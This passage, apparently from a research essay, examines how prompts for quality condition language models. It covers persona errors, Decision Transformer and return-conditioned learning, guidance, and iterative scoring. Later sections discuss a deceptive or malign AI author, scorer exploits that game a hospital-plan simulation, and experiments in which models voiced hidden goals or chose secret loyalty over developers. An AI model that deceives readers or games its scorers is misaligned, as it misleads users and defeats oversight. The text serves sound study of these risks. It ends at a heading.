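Stating the target proportions in the prompt made the average error slightly larger in all four models, although it helped with race. The models did worst on sentiment, where the target was a third of each kind. Three of the four had errors between 43.5 and 44.4 points on that task, and 44.4 is the largest possible error, which occurs when every answer about an occupation has the same sentiment. A vaguer instruction to follow real-world statistics took the models further from the real proportions of men and women than no instruction did, in all eight comparisons.

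The models' difficulty is understandable because a model writes each answer without seeing the other 99, so it can produce equal shares only by choosing at random each time, with the right probabilities. Instruction-trained models seem instead to repeat the answer that best fits the request. A quantilizer has to choose at random in the same way among all the answers in the top tenth, so a model that can't split its answers evenly between men and women is unlikely to spread them evenly over the good hospital plans.

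Training with special tokens worked much better. Jiang and colleagues added a token for each attribute, much like Quark's reward tokens, and trained the models to produce the tokens in the right proportions and then write text to match. By contrast, when the models were trained with Direct Preference Optimization, a common form of preference training, all four had an error of 50 points on a target of half men and half women, meaning that for each occupation they wrote only about men or only about women. If ordinary post-training has a similar effect on other features of text, it could help explain why the chat models in the creativity tests kept producing "microscope" and "ocean".

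This evidence covers mixtures of answers from small models, and quality was not one of the attributes. Asking for one level of skill is simpler because every answer can have the same target. Even so, the fiction prompts did not produce writing at the level of the authors they named, and the chess models that other researchers trained on world-class players' games stayed about as strong as the model they started from.

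### Caricature

A persona can also exaggerate the people it describes. In a study by Kang and colleagues, instruction-trained models playing travellers did this when they recited their lists of preferences. Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues found a milder case in haiku, short poems that traditionally describe nature. They measured how close each poem's words were in meaning to "nature". Human poems strayed from the theme, and so did GPT-4's at a high temperature. The other model poems kept closer to it, which made them more typical of haiku than the human poems were.

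Conditioning alone wouldn't cause this. Suppose that 40% of emergency physicians' plans mention a triage protocol, compared with 5% of other people's. A model that conditions perfectly on "emergency physician" mentions the protocol 40% of the time, which multiplies the odds by about 12.7. A model that treats the persona as a list of features to display may overshoot. If it counts the same evidence twice, it multiplies the odds by 12.7² ≈ 160 and mentions the protocol in 89% of its plans.

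Nobody could spot the exaggeration in a single plan that mentions one protocol, since many physicians mention it. It becomes noticeable when a plan combines many such traits. If ten of these traits were independent, about one physician in 9,500 would show all ten, compared with nearly a third of the caricatured plans. Such plans would be about 3,000 times as common under the persona as among real physicians, even though real physicians show each of the traits. Real traits tend to occur together, so the true ratio would be smaller. But an expert reader would still find, as Chakrabarty's trained judges did, that the text was assembled from familiar parts in a way few of their colleagues would have written.

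## Asking for more than the training data contains

A user can ask for a level of work that nobody in the training data reached, such as an emergency-department plan better than any yet written. As with a request for a chess rating of 3500, the data has no examples to condition on, so the result depends on how the model generalises from the levels in the data. The clearest evidence comes from small models that play video games or control simulated robots. Every record in their training data has an exact score, so researchers can ask for a score above the highest in the data, or any other score, and measure the score the model achieves.

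### Stating the score in advance

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, trained a transformer, the kind of network that most language models use, on records of play. Each record is a sequence

R̂₁, s₁, a₁, R̂₂, s₂, a₂, …, R̂_T, s_T, a_T,

where s is the situation at each step and a is the player's action. R̂ is the return-to-go, the sum of all the points still to come. If a player has 30 points at some moment and finishes the game with 90, the return-to-go at that moment is 60. The model learns to predict each action from the entries before it, so it learns what players did when they were about to earn 60 more points. Nothing else in the training marks an action as good or bad.

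The user gives the model a starting situation and a target score. The model chooses an action, the game awards points, and the program subtracts those points from the target before the next action. For example, if the target was 90 points and the model has earned 30, the new target is 60.

Chen and colleagues varied the requested score over a wide range. The achieved score was highly correlated with it on every task, and matched it almost perfectly on Pong and two of the simulated robots.

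The Decision Transformer paper also compared asking for a high score with training a plain imitator on only the top 10% of records, which is close to a quantilizer. Across eight robot tasks, on a scale where 100 is an expert program's score, Decision Transformer averaged 56.1, the top-10% imitator 56.7, and an imitator of all the records 39.5. With plenty of data, asking for a high score had about the same effect as discarding the worst 90% of records. With little data, asking worked much better. In the Atari game Breakout, Decision Transformer averaged 77 points and the top-10% imitator averaged 10, presumably because poor games still contain useful information about how the game works.

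A request can also bring out behaviour that is rare in the data. In one task, an agent has to pick up a key, cross an empty room and then reach a door. Random actions succeed 3.1% of the time. Chen and colleagues trained a model on 10,000 records of random actions. When they asked it for success, it succeeded 94.6% of the time, but every successful route was of a kind already in the data. A model trained to imitate only the successful records did about as well, at 95.1%.

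### Requests above the highest recorded score

On some Atari games, including Seaquest, asking for a score higher than any in the data also worked. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that the model can sometimes extrapolate. The gain in Seaquest was modest, with the model averaging 1,129 points when asked for 1,450, compared with 969 for an imitator given no target. Scores across the model's three training runs had a standard deviation of 189, so chance could explain much of the gap. A professional player scores about 42,000. The training records came from a program that was still learning the game, so a request could exceed everything in the data and still be far below skilled human play.

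Setting the target too high can also make results worse. Chen and colleagues set the target at an expert's score for most of the robots, but for one called HalfCheetah they got better results with a target of half that score.

In *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Nguyen, Zheng and Grover (2022) found that the outcome depends on both the data and the type of network. They compared Decision Transformer with RvS, a simpler network that takes in only the current situation and the requested average reward. On a simulated walking robot, both handled requests above the data's range when the data contained many good records. When most records were poor, RvS's performance rose with the request up to about the best recorded score and then fell quickly, while Decision Transformer's stayed roughly level. With low-quality HalfCheetah data and a request for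 expert performance, RvS scored −0.4 on the 100-point scale and Decision Transformer scored 34.5.

Nguyen and colleagues suspected that the transformer was making little use of the requested target. It receives the target and the situation as separate entries, and its attention mechanism, which sets how much weight each entry gets, can give an unfamiliar target very little. To test this, they merged the two entries so that the model could not use the situation without also using the target. The modified transformer followed requests closely within the data's range, but its performance deteriorated quickly above that range, like the simpler network's. The original transformer had therefore seemed robust because it was not responding to the higher targets.

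Their remedy was to take the top 5% of records, raise the stated scores above the highest in the data, and train the simpler network to repeat the original actions. Together with giving good records more weight in training, this raised the network's average over nine tasks from 64.6 to 76.5. When asked for a score above the highest in the data, a network trained this way mostly imitates the best records, which is close to what a user of the quantile reading would want.

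More recent results are more favourable to ambitious requests. In the doctoral thesis *Reinforcement Learning*, Ding (2026) reports that targets above the data's range generally worked better than targets inside it. But on one HalfCheetah dataset, raising the target beyond a certain point lowered performance again, and the best target varied from task to task. Ding's system also used the target differently. It gave the target to a model that predicts future situations and rewards, and a separate program used those predictions to learn which actions are valuable. Ding attributes the benefit of a high target to its making the predictions optimistic. Such optimism may help a program learn to act without enabling it to reach the target score.

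Language models receive a request for quality as separate tokens, as Decision Transformer does. If Nguyen and colleagues' finding carries over, asking in words for absurdly high quality may often change little. This is only a weak prediction, because a prompt's wording affects a language model in many more ways than a number affects a walking robot.

### How often the requested score has to occur

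Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, worked out when a model that conditions perfectly will achieve the score it is asked for. The central requirement is coverage. From every starting situation, the people or programs that produced the data must have earned exactly the requested score at least some minimum fraction α of the time:

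P(g = f | s) ≥ α,

where g is the score earned, f is the requested score and s is the starting situation. Let H be the number of steps, each worth between 0 and 1 points, and let ε be the largest chance that a step turns out differently from its usual result. If J is the average score the model achieves, then

f − J ≤ ε · (1/α + 2) · H².

When chance plays no role, ε is zero and the model achieves the requested score for any α above zero. With even a little chance, coverage matters. Suppose a task has 10 steps, a maximum score of 10 points, and an ε of 0.001. If a tenth of the records earned the requested score, the model falls short by at most 1.2 points. If only one record in a thousand earned it, the bound on the shortfall is about 100 points, which guarantees nothing because it exceeds the maximum score.

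The factor 1/α is also the largest density ratio of a label that marks records with exactly the requested score. A rare score therefore weakens two guarantees, because 1/α multiplies both the possible harm and the possible shortfall. Brandfonbrener and colleagues show that 1/α also multiplies the effect of the errors a model makes when it learns from a limited number of records.

Coverage can be very poor in long tasks, because a high total requires many good steps in one record. In one of their examples, a task of H steps where nothing depends on chance, a model needs on the order of 10^(H/2) records before requesting any total makes it prefer the better first action. For 20 steps, that is ten billion records. They also tested models on a simulated object moving around a plane, which earned points for reaching a central area and lost points for crossing a ring around it. The training data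 were random walks, which nearly always lost more in the ring than they gained in the centre. Models asked for high scores never learned to earn a positive one. When the points instead increased gradually towards the centre, the same methods did well.

If a hospital plan has ten independent parts and one writer in ten handles each part excellently, only one plan in ten billion is excellent throughout. A prompt that asks for such a plan is then asking for something with almost no examples in the training data, even though excellent examples of each part are common.

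### Selecting luck

Brandfonbrener and colleagues use a gambling example to show why chance matters. Half the people in the data choose a safe option that always pays 0.9, and the other half choose a gamble that pays 1 with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing. Only gamblers earn 1, so a model asked for a score of 1 always gambles and averages 0.1. The model would always choose the safe option if asked for 0.9.

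Lowering the request doesn't always solve the problem. In the other example, each option results in either success (1) or failure (0). One person in ten chooses an option that succeeds 90% of the time, and the other nine choose an option that succeeds 10% of the time. Out of 100 people, 9 succeed with the good option and 9 succeed with the bad one. A model asked for success therefore chooses each option half the time and succeeds in 50% of its attempts. This is well above the 18% success rate of the people in the data, but always choosing the good option would give 90%.

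Many quality labels that people use in prompts describe outcomes that depended partly on luck. The investor with the year's highest return may have put everything into one stock, and a bestselling book may have come out in the right week. A model asked to write like these people reproduces their choices without their luck. The problem can get worse as the prompt asks for greater success, because in a large group the most extreme results often come from people who took extreme risks.

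### Joining good parts of different records

A model might also produce work better than any example by recombination, joining good parts from different examples. Suppose one in 100 writers of hospital plans designs an excellent triage system, another one in 100 designs an excellent staffing rota, and nobody does both. A model that imitates one writer throughout a plan will never combine the two, but a model that writes the staffing section without regard to who wrote the triage section will do so in about one plan in 10,000. A quality label could then make those plans more frequent. They would be outside the range of the human plans, although people wrote something like each half. The halves might not fit together, for example if the triage system depends on two senior nurses whom the rota assigns to the wards.

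In a simple test, Chen and colleagues trained Decision Transformer to find short routes to a goal, using 1,000 random walks on a network of 20 points. Its routes were nearly as short as possible, and 15.8% of them joined segments from different walks.

But asking for a high score does not always produce such combinations. Brandfonbrener and colleagues give a small counterexample. Some records start at point A, where half move to a middle point and half go elsewhere. Those that reach the middle always make the wrong next move and score 0. Other records start at point B, pass through the same middle point, make the right move and score 1. The data contain every move needed to get from A to a score of 1, but no record that starts at A scores more than 0.

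A request for a score of 1 from A is therefore undefined. Half the time, a request for 0 leads to the middle point, where the model still has a target of 0 and so makes the wrong move. Someone would have to raise the target to 1 there. Even this fails with a transformer that conditions on the whole record, because no record went from A through the middle point to a score of 1.

Brandfonbrener and colleagues used two sets of simulated movements to test whether a neural network could generalise well enough to join the records. In the easy set, the usual movement from the start led to places where other records showed the way to the goal. The simple network succeeded on this set, and Decision Transformer failed completely. The hard set added records that started in the same place and went the wrong way, and the simple network failed too. It had succeeded on the easy set by following the most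 common behaviour, so the high request had contributed nothing.

Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2023) prove in *Free from Bellman Completeness* that more data of the same kind cannot always solve the problem. For any method that uses only the current situation and the remaining score, they construct a task where the data include every possible action in every situation, yet the method's average score is at least half a point below the best possible. The proof uses two tasks whose rewards differ but whose records look identical once each step's reward is replaced by the total for the rest of the record, so a learner that sees only totals can't tell which task it is in. Zhou and colleagues also show that a Decision Transformer can fail to join records, however long its memory.

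The route-finding test probably succeeded because, unusually, it set a new target at every step instead of fixing one at the start. At each step, the model predicted how many steps remained, and the program shifted that prediction strongly towards shorter routes. The target could therefore become more ambitious when the model reached a promising point, as Brandfonbrener and colleagues' counterexample requires.

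Zhou and colleagues solve the problem by creating the missing records. They train one model to predict the result of each action and another to imitate the behaviour in the data, then run the two together to generate new sequences, some of which join the beginning of one record to the end of another. They score the sequences and use them to train a model to produce high-scoring behaviour. This method outperformed the others they tried on several simulated robot tasks. Prompting a model for a brilliant plan omits the steps of trying new combinations and scoring them.

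### Making fewer mistakes than anyone

A model can also exceed every person in its data by leaving out their mistakes. *Transcendence* makes a similar claim about chess models trained on games by weaker players. A simple calculation shows how this could happen even when the training data has no quality labels.

Suppose that in a certain chess position every player finds the best move with probability 0.6, and chooses each of four bad moves with probability 0.1. A perfect imitator also finds the best move 60% of the time. If the model squares each probability and rescales them to add up to 1, as happens when a user lowers the temperature setting to one half, the best move gets

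0.6² / (0.6² + 4 · 0.1²) = 0.36 / 0.40 = 0.9.

If the model always chooses the most probable move, it finds the best one every time. It then plays better than any of the players, although they already knew every move it has learned.

Over 40 such positions, a player would choose the best move every time in about one game in 750 million. The model that always takes the most probable move does so in every game. Each move is ordinary, with a density ratio of only 1.67, but the ratio for the whole game is about 750 million. Work can therefore fall outside the human range through consistency alone, and a large density ratio for a long piece of work need not mean that any part of it is strange.

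The method depends on people making different mistakes. If 60% of players fall for the same trap, a model that always chooses the most probable move will make their mistake every time. Similarly, choosing the most common suggestion for each section of a hospital plan removes individual blunders but keeps the errors that most of the profession shares, and discards any good idea that only a few people have had.

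### Guidance

Guidance is a way of strengthening a label beyond its ordinary effect, and developers of image generators use it widely. Instead of sampling in proportion to P(x) · P(L | x), as conditioning does, it samples in proportion to

P(x) · P(L | x)^g,

where g is the strength. With g = 1, this is ordinary conditioning. With g = 3, it is equivalent to conditioning on three independent juries all giving the answer the same prize.

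In the earlier example, the label appeared on 20% of the answers in the top tenth and 1% of the rest. The table shows how guidance changes the mixture.

| Strength g | Weight of the top tenth | Weight of the rest | Share from the top tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 · 0.2 = 0.02 | 0.9 · 0.01 = 0.009 | 69% |
| 2 | 0.1 · 0.2² = 0.004 | 0.9 · 0.01² = 0.00009 | 97.8% |
| 3 | 0.1 · 0.2³ = 0.0008 | 0.9 · 0.01³ = 0.0000009 | 99.9% |

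This adds little risk for the benefit it brings. The largest density ratio rises only from 6.9 to about 10, and the noisy label becomes almost a perfect 0.1-quantilizer. In a set of 10,000 answers, we would expect only about eight to win all three prizes, so guidance can also approximate a request that very few examples match.

This tradeoff depends on the best answers being the ones that fit the label most closely. Suppose we add the boastful press releases from the earlier example, which make up one answer in 10,000 and carry the label 80% of the time. They are about 0.3% of the output at g = 1, 6% at g = 3, about half at g = 5, and 99.9% at g = 10. Guidance is exponential weighting with log P(L | x) as the score and β = 1/g, so at high strength it favors the answers most likely to carry the label, and answers that exaggerate the label's typical features can dominate the output.

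A language model writes one token at a time, so it can't apply this formula to whole answers directly. A practical version runs the model twice at each step, once with the label in the prompt and once without. If h is the text so far and t is a possible next token, the program chooses t in proportion to

P(t | h) · [P(t | h, L) / P(t | h)]^g.

By Bayes' rule, the ratio in brackets is proportional to P(L | h, t), the average chance of earning the label over all the ways the text could continue after t. The program raises this average to the power g, whereas the exact formula raises each complete answer's chance to that power before averaging. The results differ whenever some continuations are much better than others.

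Suppose a plan can begin in two equally likely ways. After a cautious opening, every plan has an 11% chance of winning a prize. After a bold opening, half the plans have a 20% chance and half have a 1% chance, for an average of 10.5%. With g = 3, exact guidance would choose the bold opening 75% of the time, because the best plans begin that way. Token-by-token guidance uses only the averages and chooses it 47% of the time. It can therefore miss excellent work that starts with a risky choice, even if the model's probabilities are exactly right.

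### Trying to beat earlier attempts

Repeated requests can take a model much further from its training data than a single request can, if something outside the model scores the results. A user might ask for 20 hospital plans, estimate each plan's waiting times with a computer simulation, then give the model the best plan and its score and ask for a better one.

Suppose that the scores of ordinary plans are normally distributed, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Most changes to a plan make it worse, so suppose also that a new version scores on average 1 point less than the plan it revises, with the same standard deviation. The best of 20 new versions still scores, on average, about 0.87 points more than the plan they revise. If each round revises the best version from the previous round, the score rises by about 8.7 points after ten rounds and 200 plans. The best of 200 ordinary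 plans would score only about 2.7. Real gains would probably shrink as the plans improved.

Coverage explains the difference. Fewer than one ordinary plan in 10¹⁷ would score 8.7, so a model asked for that score in a single request has essentially no examples to draw on. In each round, however, about one version in six beats its parent. The model only needs to produce a small improvement some of the time for the simulation to find it. Sam Marks's proposal to ask for "pretty good" research and gradually raise the standard and Quark's repeated cycles of scoring and training both rely on the same principle.

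The scorer's mistakes accumulate in the same way. If a greeting at the door stops the clock in the simulation, as in the earlier example, one version will eventually exploit this and win its round, and all later plans will descend from it. A single selection from human plans could make the trick at most 20 times as common as it was among people, but here it can spread to every plan after appearing once by chance.

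Without a scorer, a user who types "make it better" ten times and accepts every reply depends entirely on the model's ability to tell whether a change is an improvement. If the model had no such ability, the plan in this example would lose about a point in every round.

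## Whom the model takes the author to be

The game-playing models in the previous section learned from scores, and their records contained almost nothing about who had played. Text contains far more evidence about its source, so a request for an emergency-department plan better than any yet written raises the question of who would write such a plan or claim to have written it. The author could be a brilliant physician, a novelist, a fraud or an AI system. If the prompt mentions only the quality of the work, the output depends on how much probability the model assigns to each kind of author.

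### Praise that suggests fiction

Cleo Nardo's 2023 online essay *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)* describes a common kind of prompt that begins with flattery. The prompt introduces a character called Alice, who is smart, honest and able to consult an online encyclopaedia, and then has another character ask her the user's question. Nardo writes that this normally works better than asking the question alone, because replies on the internet are more likely to be correct when the text has already described the speaker as smart and honest.

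Some users take the flattery much further. In Nardo's example, "Jane has 9000 IQ", owns a computer of unlimited power and is perfectly honest and good. Nobody has an IQ of 9000, so a text that claims someone does is probably fiction. In bad films and novels, supposedly brilliant characters make stupid mistakes whenever the plot requires it. Nardo concludes that Jane will make more mistakes than Alice. The model will show her inventing gadgets more often, but will be less likely to have her recite a correct blueprint for one.

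Praise could help up to a point and then do harm, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose speakers who aren't described answer 80% of questions correctly, clever people in factual texts answer 95% correctly, and "brilliant" characters in fiction answer 70% correctly. If a fifth of the texts that call someone smart are fiction, Alice, who is called smart, answers 0.8 · 95% + 0.2 · 70% = 90% correctly. If 99% of the texts that mention an IQ of 9000 are fiction, Jane, who is given that IQ, answers only about 70% correctly.

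A user might try to fix the prompt about Jane by stating that the story is completely true. Nardo argues that this fails because the statement is part of the same text, so the model can treat it as fiction too. It could even backfire, since people who write factual reports rarely begin by insisting that the reports are factual.

The essay reports no test of the argument, and no published experiment appears to have measured how the number of mistakes changes as the praise rises from "smart" to "world-class" to "9000 IQ". Luz de Araujo and colleagues came closest, with six personas that ranged from uneducated to graduate level. They checked whether the models' scores rose with the persona's education level and found that the effects were often inconsistent or negligible. Millions of people reach the highest of these levels, so the study can't show whether accuracy falls once the praise becomes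 unbelievable. A better test would also include a short story about a modestly clever Alice. If fiction causes the mistakes, accuracy should fall there too, even without the extreme praise.

### When the best work comes from machines

Some work is beyond people but not machines. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), by Evan Hubinger, Adam Jermyn and colleagues, discusses requests for such work as part of asking how people could safely use a very capable text predictor. Its example is a request for "an exceptionally strong chess game". In 1990, the most likely source of such a game was a pair of exceptional human players. By 2022, machines had overtaken people, and a sufficiently strong game had almost certainly come from a computer.

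Bayes' rule shows how large the shift can be:

P(AI | work) = P(AI) · P(work | AI) / [P(AI) · P(work | AI) + P(human) · P(work | human)].

Suppose that one author in 1,000 is an AI system. Suppose also that a human author produces an extraordinary hospital plan with probability 0.000001 and an AI author with probability 0.01. A model that conditions perfectly on the extraordinary plan then gives an AI author a probability of

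0.001 · 0.01 / (0.001 · 0.01 + 0.999 · 0.000001) ≈ 0.91.

For an ordinary good plan, which people produce with probability 0.1 and AI systems with probability 0.5, the result is only about 0.5%. The table also covers a request of intermediate difficulty and the case where AI systems write a tenth of all text. All figures are invented.

| Plan requested | Chance that a human author produces it | Chance that an AI author produces it | Probability of an AI author, if 1 author in 1,000 is an AI | Same, if 1 in 10 is |
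|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5% | 36% |
| Excellent | 0.001 | 0.1 | 9% | 92% |
| Extraordinary | 0.000001 | 0.01 | 91% | 99.9% |

When AI authors are rare, only an extreme request makes an AI author likely, but a request for excellent work is enough once they are common. Hubinger and colleagues expect the problem to grow for both reasons in the table, as AI systems write more of the training text and become better than people at more tasks.

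This weakens the quantilizer's guarantee, which depends on a base distribution that people trust. In the example, 99.9% of the authors are human, but the request makes an AI author about 900 times as likely. The model still selects from its base distribution, but almost entirely from the small part that people didn't write.

### A deceptive author

Hubinger and colleagues worry about a malign superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than people that would publish work to manipulate its readers. They consider a request for a full solution to the AI alignment problem, the problem of building AI systems that reliably do what people intend. If people are very unlikely to find a solution within a year, the most probable source of a text that claims to contain one might be a deceptive AI. Work by an AI system isn't necessarily dangerous, however, since a chess engine's moves may be far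 better than a person's without being meant to mislead anyone.

A deceiver has an advantage because its work only has to look right. Suppose one AI author in 100 is malign, so that malign AIs make up one in 100,000 of all authors. A harmless AI produces the extraordinary hospital plan with probability 0.01, as before, while a malign one always produces a convincing imitation. A text that fits the request then comes from a malign AI 48% of the time, a harmless AI 47% of the time, and a person 5% of the time. Without that advantage, malign AIs would account for less than 1% of these texts. The argument depends much more on how easily a deceiver can fake the work than on whether the author is an AI.

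Hubinger and colleagues derive a limit on safe requests from this. A malign superintelligence that can fake any evidence will fit almost any description. Once a request describes something less likely than the existence of such a system, the system becomes the most likely explanation. Adding details to the request doesn't help if the system could fake those too.

Jermyn's *Quantilizers and Generative Models* raises the same concern about severe selection, using the example of a deceptive AI posing as a biologist. Jermyn calls this possibility very bad and is not sure how to avoid it. Asking for a good person doesn't remove the danger. Jermyn notes that even an ordinary request may produce someone who wrongly believes they are good, and that a deceptive AI would also describe itself as good.

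The model doesn't need to have seen a malign superintelligence, or to be one, to imitate one. Hubinger and colleagues compare such a model to a human researcher who tries to write exactly what a malign superintelligence would write. That researcher's advice would be untrustworthy, even though the researcher has only human abilities. But the comparison also suggests a limit to the danger, because a model of ordinary ability might imitate the malice without being able to imitate the superintelligence, and a careful reader would have a reasonable chance of detecting the malice.

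### Early samples from GPT-3.5

*Conditioning Predictive Models* includes a few samples from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 models, which are now mainly of historical interest. Given the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", one model produced a text that began by saying there was unfortunately no single solution. When the researchers added "ARC Technical Report" (for the Alignment Research Center) to the title, the model produced an article that claimed to present a full solution, but they couldn't tell whether it was the model's best attempt. A prompt can describe only how a document looks, so a document that merely looks impressive will also satisfy it.

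In another sample, the model seems to attribute its own writing to a machine. It had written a bland article on the future of AI, and when the researchers asked for the author at the end, it answered "an AI writer". When they asked at the beginning instead, it answered "Sophia". The article's blandness may have made an AI author more probable. But Hubinger and colleagues also suggest that an article may name its author at the end only when an AI wrote it, and that instruction training may have inclined the model to say it was an AI. The same prompt later gave different output, even at temperature zero.

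Their informal tests with dates suggest that the model was poor at identifying where a text came from. It often classified a newspaper article as authentic when dated before 2022 but inauthentic when dated later. Yet it could reject an article dated 2050 and accept the same article dated 2100. It also accepted reports of midterm elections in years that had none and of snow in New York in July. A model that misses such obvious clues is unlikely to compare the probabilities of one-in-a-million authors correctly, though newer models may do much better.

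### Keeping the author human

One remedy is to make the source of a text explicit. Hubinger and colleagues propose adding each document's web address and date to the training text, inside special tags placed at random points. A user could then request a document from a particular site on a particular date, and the model could less easily satisfy that request with fiction than if the source were given only in the document's text. A user could also interrupt an answer at any point, open a tag and see what source the model fills in. Researchers could use this to test the argument about authors directly, by requesting better and better hospital plans and recording when the model stops filling in medical journals. But the tags in the training text would have to be accurate, because the model would learn from false ones that a tag can be wrong.

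A prompt can also include news that makes powerful AI systems unlikely, such as a disaster at the factories that make computer chips, an "AI winter" in which progress stalls, or a nuclear war that some researchers survive. These scenarios can reduce the probability of an AI author in the future, but not below the probability the model gives to a superintelligence that already exists. An improbable scenario also makes the whole request less likely, which again favours strange explanations.

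Developers could instead train only on text from before AI writing became common, although the model would then lack recent knowledge. Or they could remove AI-written text from newer data. Hubinger and colleagues doubt that filtering would be enough. If the filter misses some AI text, training would not teach the model never to imitate an AI. A malign system could also persuade people to write text that serves its goals.

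Splitting a hard task into easier requests might keep each request within human ability. The requests have to be independent, because feeding one answer into the next prompt makes the whole sequence less plausible as human work. For example, a year of research that appears overnight looks less human than the same research spread over a year. Risk also accumulates across separate requests. If each has a one-in-1,000 chance of producing a deceptive author, a user who makes 1,000 requests should expect about one such author.

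Hubinger and colleagues' simplest proposal is to ask for less. A user would write a list of steadily less likely requests, measure the quality of the answers, and stop when it no longer improves. Asking for more than a model can do makes an AI author more probable without improving the work. For the exam questions discussed earlier, where expert personas rarely improved accuracy, a user following this rule would often stop at the plain question. The drawback is that a user can't obtain work that no conceivable group of people could produce, which Hubinger and colleagues consider essentially impossible to request safely by conditioning alone.

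### The assistant as a default author

These proposals assume that the model infers the author of each text afresh, but most people use a post-trained assistant. According to the online essay *llms roleplay characters*, post-training teaches the model that one character, the Assistant, writes all of its text. If so, a request for extraordinary work can't shift the probability from human authors to AI authors, because the model already takes the author to be an AI. The result then depends on what kind of AI the model takes the Assistant to be.

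Research reviewed by Marks and colleagues suggests that the Assistant is modelled largely on people. Researchers found a direction in models' internal activity with the Assistant at one extreme, close to helpful human professionals. The same direction exists before post-training. The Assistant also sometimes writes as if it were human, as when Claude Sonnet 4.5 explained sugar cravings by referring to "our ancestors" and "our bodies". An AI author modelled on people may stay closer to the human range than the chess example suggests.

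The default can still shift. Marks and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4 what made it different from other assistants, and started its private reasoning with an unfinished sentence about hiding a secret goal. The model completed the sentence with "making paperclips", a stock goal of dangerous AIs in fiction. They find it extremely implausible that post-training encouraged that goal, and think the model produced one that fitted familiar descriptions of AI. Its answer to the user was harmless. The model did fill in a malign AI character, but it was responding to a leading half-sentence rather than a request for better work.

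Further training provides stronger evidence that models infer something about authors. A model trained to write insecure code can come to express a wish to harm people. Another model, trained on archaic names for birds, stated that the United States has 38 states, as it did in the late nineteenth century. Marks and colleagues explain both results by the sort of person who would write the training examples. Someone who sabotages code may well be malicious, and someone who uses archaic bird names probably lives in the past. But thousands of training examples provide much more evidence about an author than one phrase in a prompt, so these results don't show that "world-class" has a similar effect.

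Other observations count against treating an assistant as a pure predictor. Marks and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue a message in which the user was tossing a coin to choose between a dice problem (heads) and a program for poisoning a city's water (tails). The model continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Across 50 versions of the test, it consistently favoured the result that led to the task it preferred, while the model before post-training usually gave both results about equal probability. Post-training had therefore changed the model's predictions even when someone else was supposed to be writing. A calculation based only on how often people and AI systems write each kind of text would not account for this change.

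### AI in the training text

The first chatbots had no earlier chatbots to imitate, but the training text of later models includes conversations with their predecessors and articles about them. Marks and colleagues report that this material appears to influence the characters that current assistants play.

The wording of expert personas may therefore suggest an AI author even when the requested work is ordinary. People often begin a prompt with "You are a world-class physicist" but seldom begin a report that way, and an AI system writes the text that follows a prompt. Suppose that the phrase precedes one in ten million human texts and one in 1,000 AI texts. If one text in 1,000 is by an AI, Bayes' rule again gives a probability of about 91% that the author is an AI. Models can associate a prompt with its use in software. When Marks and colleagues sent Claude Opus 4.5 only the word "prompt"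 in curly brackets, which programmers use as a placeholder, it continued with computer code for sending requests to an AI model.

How such an AI author behaves depends partly on what the training text says about AI. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by training language models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, varying only the material about AI. One model learned from ordinary data. For another, they filtered out most discussion of AI, along with negative portrayals of intelligent machines such as HAL 9000. The filter flagged 9.3% of the main pretraining data, which measures how much of the text was about AI rather than written by it. Two more models learned from the ordinary data plus about 1% synthetic documents, which showed AI systems in high-stakes situations behaving badly for one model and well for the other.

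They then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it 4,174 situations with two possible actions. In one, an AI designing its successor can make the new system faithful to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own goals. The table shows how often the models chose the misaligned action before post-training. The synthetic documents described situations like those in the first set of questions but not like those in the second.

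| Training text | Situations like those in the synthetic documents | Other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Random guessing between two options would produce the misaligned action half the time, so the figures of 45% and 51% aren't evidence that stories about dangerous AI gave these models a strong tendency to behave badly. The evidence that positive examples work is much better, especially since the effect carried over to situations the documents didn't cover. Adding positive examples also worked better than removing discussion of AI. Tice and colleagues suggest that the filtered model had hardly seen an AI face a high-stakes decision, whereas the positive documents often showed one considering the harmful action and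 rejecting it.

The benefit lasted through post-training. With a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model that had read about well-behaved AI chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. The model that had read about badly behaved AI also did better than the ordinary-text model after post-training, so negative examples don't necessarily do lasting harm. Tice and colleagues suggest that seeing bad behaviour early may make it easier for post-training to remove.

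These results weaken the inference from "an AI wrote this" to "a malign AI wrote this", because developers can influence which kind of AI a model imitates. But the models were small, and choosing between two written options is much easier than behaving well over a long task. The experiment also didn't vary the quality of work requested, so it can't show whether asking for something extraordinary makes a model adopt a worse character. Tice and colleagues have released their models and questions, so other researchers could add "You are the most capable AI ever built" before each question and count how many choices change.

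## Asking a reward-trained model for its best

"Give the best possible answer" makes more sense as a goal than as evidence about who wrote the text, and training with rewards could make a model act on that goal.

In reward training, a model attempts a task many times, a program or a person scores each attempt, and the developers adjust the model so that the steps that led to high scores become more likely, even if no person has ever taken them. The score usually depends on the task's instructions. If graders mark down short answers when the prompt asked for thorough ones, the model learns that "thorough" calls for more work. It could learn something similar about "best", so that the word determines how hard it works toward a result.

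Exponential weighting, the ideal result of reward training with a KL penalty, illustrates what this could do. Suppose 1% of hospital plans are excellent and score 4, one in 100,000 stops the clock at the door and scores 12, and the rest score 0. Suppose also that asking for the best makes the model weight the score more heavily, as if the developers had lowered β.

| Selection | Ordinary plans | Excellent plans | Clock trick |
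|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 1% | 0.001% |
| β = 4 | 97% | 2.7% | 0.02% |
| β = 2 | 93% | 6.9% | 0.4% |
| β = 1 | 31% | 17% | 51% |
| 0.1-quantilizer | 90% | 10% | 0.01% |

Mild pressure mostly makes excellent plans more common, while stronger pressure mostly produces the trick. The quantilizer's cap keeps the trick rare. The idea that the word "best" acts on a real assistant like a lower β is a guess, and the evidence is indirect.

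### What OpenAI and Anthropic advise

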